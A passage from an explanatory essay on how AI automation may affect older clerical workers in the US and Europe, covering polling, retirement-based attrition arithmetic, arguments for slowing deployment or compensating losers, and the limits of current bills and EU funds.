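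An older worker who lost her job would lose more of her remaining earnings than a younger one, because she is much less likely to find another job. But pollsters usually ask whether people expect a loss, not how badly it would hurt. The Federal Reserve figures also cover only people who are still working, so they leave out anyone who has already retired to avoid the new system.

People can also object to AI for reasons unrelated to their own jobs. Most adults over 65 are retired and have no job to lose, though many have children and grandchildren looking for work. A 53-year-old teacher who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders regularly uses AI at work but worries about its effect on children and privacy. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, a concern that doesn't depend on having a job.

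The polls that found people think AI is moving too fast didn't ask them to give up growth or cheaper services in exchange for a slower pace, so 64 percent probably overstates how many would support real limits. The AP-NORC respondents also thought economic growth was important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Voters who are angry about AI have no obvious way to show it at an election, because neither party is widely trusted on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Kurer and Palier argue that this kind of gap favors newcomers, who can appeal to vague fears more easily than parties that have to defend a record. Voters may also direct their anger at something more visible than a clerk's lost job, such as data centers, the buildings full of computers that run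 AI. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers featured prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

### The case for slowing deployment

A slower pace lets ordinary retirement do work that layoffs would otherwise do. About 8 percent of American workers aged 50 to 69 leave the labor force in an average year. If a firm doesn't replace them, the share of its older staff who have gone after n years is

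1 − 0.92ⁿ

or 15 percent after two years and 34 percent after five. Suppose new software lets an insurer manage with a third fewer older clerks. If it makes the change over five years, it need not force anyone out. If it does so in two, about 18 in every 100 older clerks will lose their jobs, having planned to stay. Slow change also gives people time to learn.

One objection to slowing deployment is that it delays the benefits for everyone, including older workers whom AI would help. Another is that it shifts part of the burden onto young people, because firms that shrink through retirement do so by hiring less. Small Dutch firms cut hiring when their older staff had to stay longer. Employers in AI-exposed occupations already seem to be hiring fewer people in their twenties, who are also among the most hostile to AI.

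A pause in developing new models wouldn't necessarily help a clerk either. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders, while President Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. That debate is about how powerful the next models should be, but an insurer could still install existing models, which most occupations are far from using fully. Slowing the change to protect older clerks would require rules on how quickly employers can cut jobs.

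### The case for speed with compensation

The opposite view is that AI's gains will be large enough to compensate the people who lose out, so it makes little sense to hold everyone back. Colantone, one of the robot researchers, is somewhat reassured that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, because governments could in principle tax those firms to help the losers.

Compensating older clerks for their losses looks affordable. The 57-year-old clerk on $40,000 who had planned to work until 65 stood to lose about $146,000 on average. If AI caused the same loss for 100,000 clerks a year, paying each of them in full would cost $14.6 billion a year, or about 0.05 percent of US GDP.

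Governments would find it harder to target the payments than to fund them, because they would have to decide whose job AI took or else pay everyone who loses a job at that age, which would cost far more. People also have reason to doubt that the money will come. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, lapsed in 2022 while imports were still displacing people. The New York compositors got their guarantee in writing before the machines were installed, when they could still refuse. A clerk who accepts the software now in return for a promise of later compensation has nothing left to bargain with if the promise is broken.

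In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on institutions than on AI's abilities. The slow spread of the office computer supports their argument. If they are right, older clerks will get some of the time that advocates of a slowdown want, even without a law, and governments would do better to use that time to fix benefits, pensions and training.

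But even if a technology takes fifteen years to spread through the economy, one insurer can close its claims department in a month, and clerks in the same few occupations could face many such closures at around the same time.

### What current measures would do for a 58-year-old clerk

Suppose software takes over most of a claims department's work and the insurer lays off a 58-year-old clerk who had hoped to work until 65.

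In the United States, the House bill to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance would help a laid-off older worker only if foreign trade had contributed to her layoff. The Senate's National Workforce Transition Fund bill could give her a training account and limited transition aid. Neither bill would secure her old job. Judging by Washington State figures for older men, a year of technical courses would not quite pay for itself by age 65 unless she was unlikely to find work that year anyway. Women gained more from such courses, however.

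A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. It would give laid-off workers no money, but it might show whether there are many of them, provided that employers report honestly.

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers can already help pay for retraining and job-search support after layoffs caused by automation. A national government has to apply, and the fund generally requires at least 200 lost jobs, so closing one small department usually would not qualify. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or assesses staff. The law would require a person to make decisions such as dismissals. Like the screen-work rules of 1990, it would improve how employers treat workers but would not guarantee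 that they keep their jobs.

Her biggest risk is that she never works again, and none of these measures is aimed at it. A payment that lasted until her pension began would address that risk, but it would have the same drawback as Finland's unemployment tunnel.
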